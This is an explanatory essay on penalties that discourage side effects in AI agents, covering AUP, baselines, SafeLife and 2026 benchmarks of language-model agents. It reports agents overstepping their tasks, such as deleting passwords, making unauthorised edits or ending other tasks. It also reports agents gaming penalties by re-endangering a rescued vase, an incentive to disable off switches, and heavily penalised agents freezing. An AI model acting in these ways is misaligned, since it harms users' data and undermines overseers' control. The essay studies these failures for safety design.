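AUP reward(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

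In this formula, *a* is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal. Both sums run over all auxiliary goals. The sum in the denominator keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ has the same role as β.

In the same vase example, suppose the two auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase and reaching the window, and that an agent that does nothing could earn 0.9 on the flowers and 0.6 on the window. Stepping onto the vase cuts the flower value to 0 and raises the window value to 0.7, because the agent is now nearer the window. The changes add up to 1.0, which is two-thirds of the 1.5 in the denominator. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty for the step is about 0.45. The penalty for a step around the vase that only raises the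 window value to 0.65 is about 0.02.

Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals could be random instead of hand-picked like the flowers goal. Breaking a thing interferes with many goals, so a few arbitrary ones will often be enough to detect the damage, and five were enough in their tests. The penalty also counts gains in ability, as with the window. This matters when an agent is about to be switched off, because disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

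### What the agent's effects are compared with

Both penalties need a baseline, and a bad one can teach an agent to do harm. The simplest is the starting state, meaning the state of the world when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent, as when a clock's hands move or other people act. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a customer to eat. Eating sushi is irreversible, so the agent could preserve more of the starting state by taking the dish away. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and one with relative reachability and a starting-state baseline scored 0.

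The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Using it solved the sushi problem but created another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. Its best plan was to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

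The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change and has no reason to undo a good result. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in both tests. However, the baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so its breaking is part of the new baseline. Developers can address this by simulating the future with and without the action and comparing the two.

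That still leaves a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the broken vase counts as the default outcome and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Similarly, an agent that lifted the cover off an oil tank to take a sample would have no reason to replace it, and the ducks that drowned later would not add to its penalty.

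Their remedy was to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the job began, and to reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, leaving out those that would have become impossible anyway. This comparison can bring back the agent's incentive to undo a rescue. In the 2018 tests, a version of relative reachability that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this problem, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so it drew no penalty.

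All these baselines assume that "doing nothing" can be defined. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as no harm by comparison.

The choice of baseline also affected how the two penalties compared. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, which checked whether an agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, return a rescued vase to its belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. The full version of AUP passed all five, but it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Relative reachability, run with an inaction baseline, failed on the off switch and the vase. The researchers expected it to pass both with their baseline and a penalty on gains, so the result is stronger evidence about these design choices than about which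 penalty is better.

### SafeLife

Grid worlds like these have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns of live cells in some places or removing them in others. Green patterns grow among these and are easy to disrupt, but the agent earns nothing for creating or removing them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, so a perfect score is zero.

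They first tried a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, and had the agents play each of 100 fixed levels ten times. Larger penalties reduced side effects, but the agents also completed much less useful work. Without a penalty, agents completed 48 percent of the work of creating patterns and had a side-effect score of 0.35. With λ at 1, they completed 42 percent and scored 0.21, and with λ at 2, they completed 27 percent and scored 0.13.

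The penalty did worse on levels with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random. When agents had to remove patterns on these levels, a λ of only 0.5 raised the damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed the new growth to restore the starting state. Similarly, an agent with this penalty that starts looking after a farm in March might have a reason to knock down the nests that swallows build in May. A person who did that would commit an offence under all three readings of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

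Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They trained a small neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal instead of designing one by hand. They compared AUP with the same training method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without it | Task reward with AUP |
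|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

The last row is the most encouraging, because the simple penalty on changed cells usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. On levels without spawners, however, the simple penalty often prevented more damage than AUP did. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the agents trained on more levels. When λ was raised far enough, the agent stopped moving, like one that refuses to do anything that might kill a bird.

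### Penalties without a purpose test

Neither penalty depends on what the agent is trying to do. A landscaping agent would be penalized as much for hitting a nest by accident in long grass as for knocking one down to reach some ivy. An agent making an omelette would be penalized for breaking the eggs, though the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. In this respect the penalties work like the broad reading of the Act. The inaction baseline is also close to what lawyers call cause in fact, since both depend on what would have happened if the agent or defendant had not acted.

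In practice, though, a penalty discourages only the harms that the agent has learned to predict. If nothing in its training connected a new kind of machine with dead birds, the risk to birds would not affect its decision to use the machine. So although the penalty should count a broad range of harms, the ones it can prevent are closer to those covered by the foreseeability reading.

Penalties are also less precise than the Act about what they protect. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so losing a house sparrow, which the Act doesn't protect, matters as much as losing a bobolink. Krakovna and colleagues suggested letting people teach the agent which states matter more. AUP penalizes a bird's death only if it changes how well the agent could do on an auxiliary goal, so a mower whose auxiliary goals all concern grass might get no penalty. The developer could add a goal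 that needs live birds, such as filming the bobolinks in July. But the developer would then have to think of the birds in advance, which is part of the original problem.

### Language-model agents in offices and on computers

Nobody can calculate relative reachability exactly for an agent that runs an office's email, because that would require knowing how reachable every state is from every other. Recent tests of language-model agents instead compare what the agent did with what the user authorised.

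*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as any change the agent made that the user had not authorised, apart from routine bookkeeping. A program, rather than a human or AI judge, checked for such changes in the record of the agent's actions. The models met the user's goal in 89.2 percent of 2,211 runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs. In 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal, they also made unauthorised changes that a test of success alone would have missed.

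Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. A user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they went ahead without asking 38.8 percent of the time. On the clear tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target was linked to other items, as a meeting in a recurring series is, than when it stood alone.

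GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1 and 87.6 percent), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. Each model attempted each task once, and the test did not measure how much harm the changes would have done.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products about 7,500 times on harmless requests. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four products deleted the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went beyond its task in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model it used, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another.

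They also found that tests can make agents look safer than they are. In paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a paragraph stating what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped 17.1 percent of the time when that paragraph was removed. Users seldom write such a paragraph, so the 17.1 percent figure is probably closer to what happens in ordinary use.

Many of these failures are not strictly side effects. An agent that forwards the wrong email has chosen that email as its target, like the hunter who mistakes a woodcock for a grouse. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents will cause harm as a means to an end. In each of its 268 cases, an agent's job requires something another task is already using, such as a booked room, and the agent can end the other task. Ending it would be like knocking down a nest to get at the ivy.

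*SEAM* (2026) is closer to the foreseeability reading, because its hazards are ones that a careful human assistant would notice. It gives agents ordinary requests in which the danger becomes apparent only when they combine two harmless facts, such as a guest's nut allergy on one screen and a dish's ingredients on another. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses vaguer versions of existing tasks to test whether coding agents do harm even when they complete a task correctly.

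These tests are poor at detecting diffuse harm. The check in *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores actions that only read information, so it would not flag an agent that helped overload a website by requesting thousands of pages. Qu and colleagues count reading only when the agent opens sensitive files, such as stored passwords.

### When each agent's share is too small to count

A penalty on each action can handle scattered harms, such as the lost nests at the thousand sites, if the penalty is proportional to the expected loss.

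The inaction baseline fails when the harm depends on what other agents do. Suppose a hundred farms use agents to pump water from a marsh, and the nests there fail if more than 50 farms pump in the same week. All hundred pump, and the nests fail. Each agent's penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which that agent alone did nothing. The other 99 would still have destroyed the nests, so every agent's penalty is zero. The comparison is accurate for each agent but misses the harm they cause together. If the agents had pumped in turn, the fifty-first might have received the penalty for all the damage and the first fifty none.

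A change may also be too small or too far away to affect the estimates used to calculate the penalty. Turner and colleagues noted this problem for distant effects. The experiments described above tested one agent at a time, and the first version of SafeLife had no tasks for several agents.

Making the penalty stricter does not solve this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting λ as the agent works, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The total can still grow with the number of sites. An agent that loses one nest for every 500 sites loses two nests at 1,000 sites and 200 at 100,000.

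A shared limit applies to the combined effect of all the agents. At the marsh, a regulator could issue 50 pumping permits a week, and an agent without one would have to wait, so no agent would need to work out whether the water it pumped made the difference. For nests, a permit could cap the losses in a region for a season and divide the allowance among companies or developers. Agents would report each loss against the allowance, and when it ran out they would postpone the remaining work until the young birds had left. The 2015 law on bridge swallows already requires that kind of reporting.

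Such a limit would need inspectors, because a company that looked for dead birds and reported them honestly would use up its allowance faster than one that never looked. Regulators would also have to divide the allowance in advance, or companies would rush to clear their land early in the season. Someone would have to choose the number too, because a reward function can't determine it. The Interior Secretary already makes that kind of decision for hunting, but companies don't need a share of a limit on accidental deaths while the department considers those deaths lawful.
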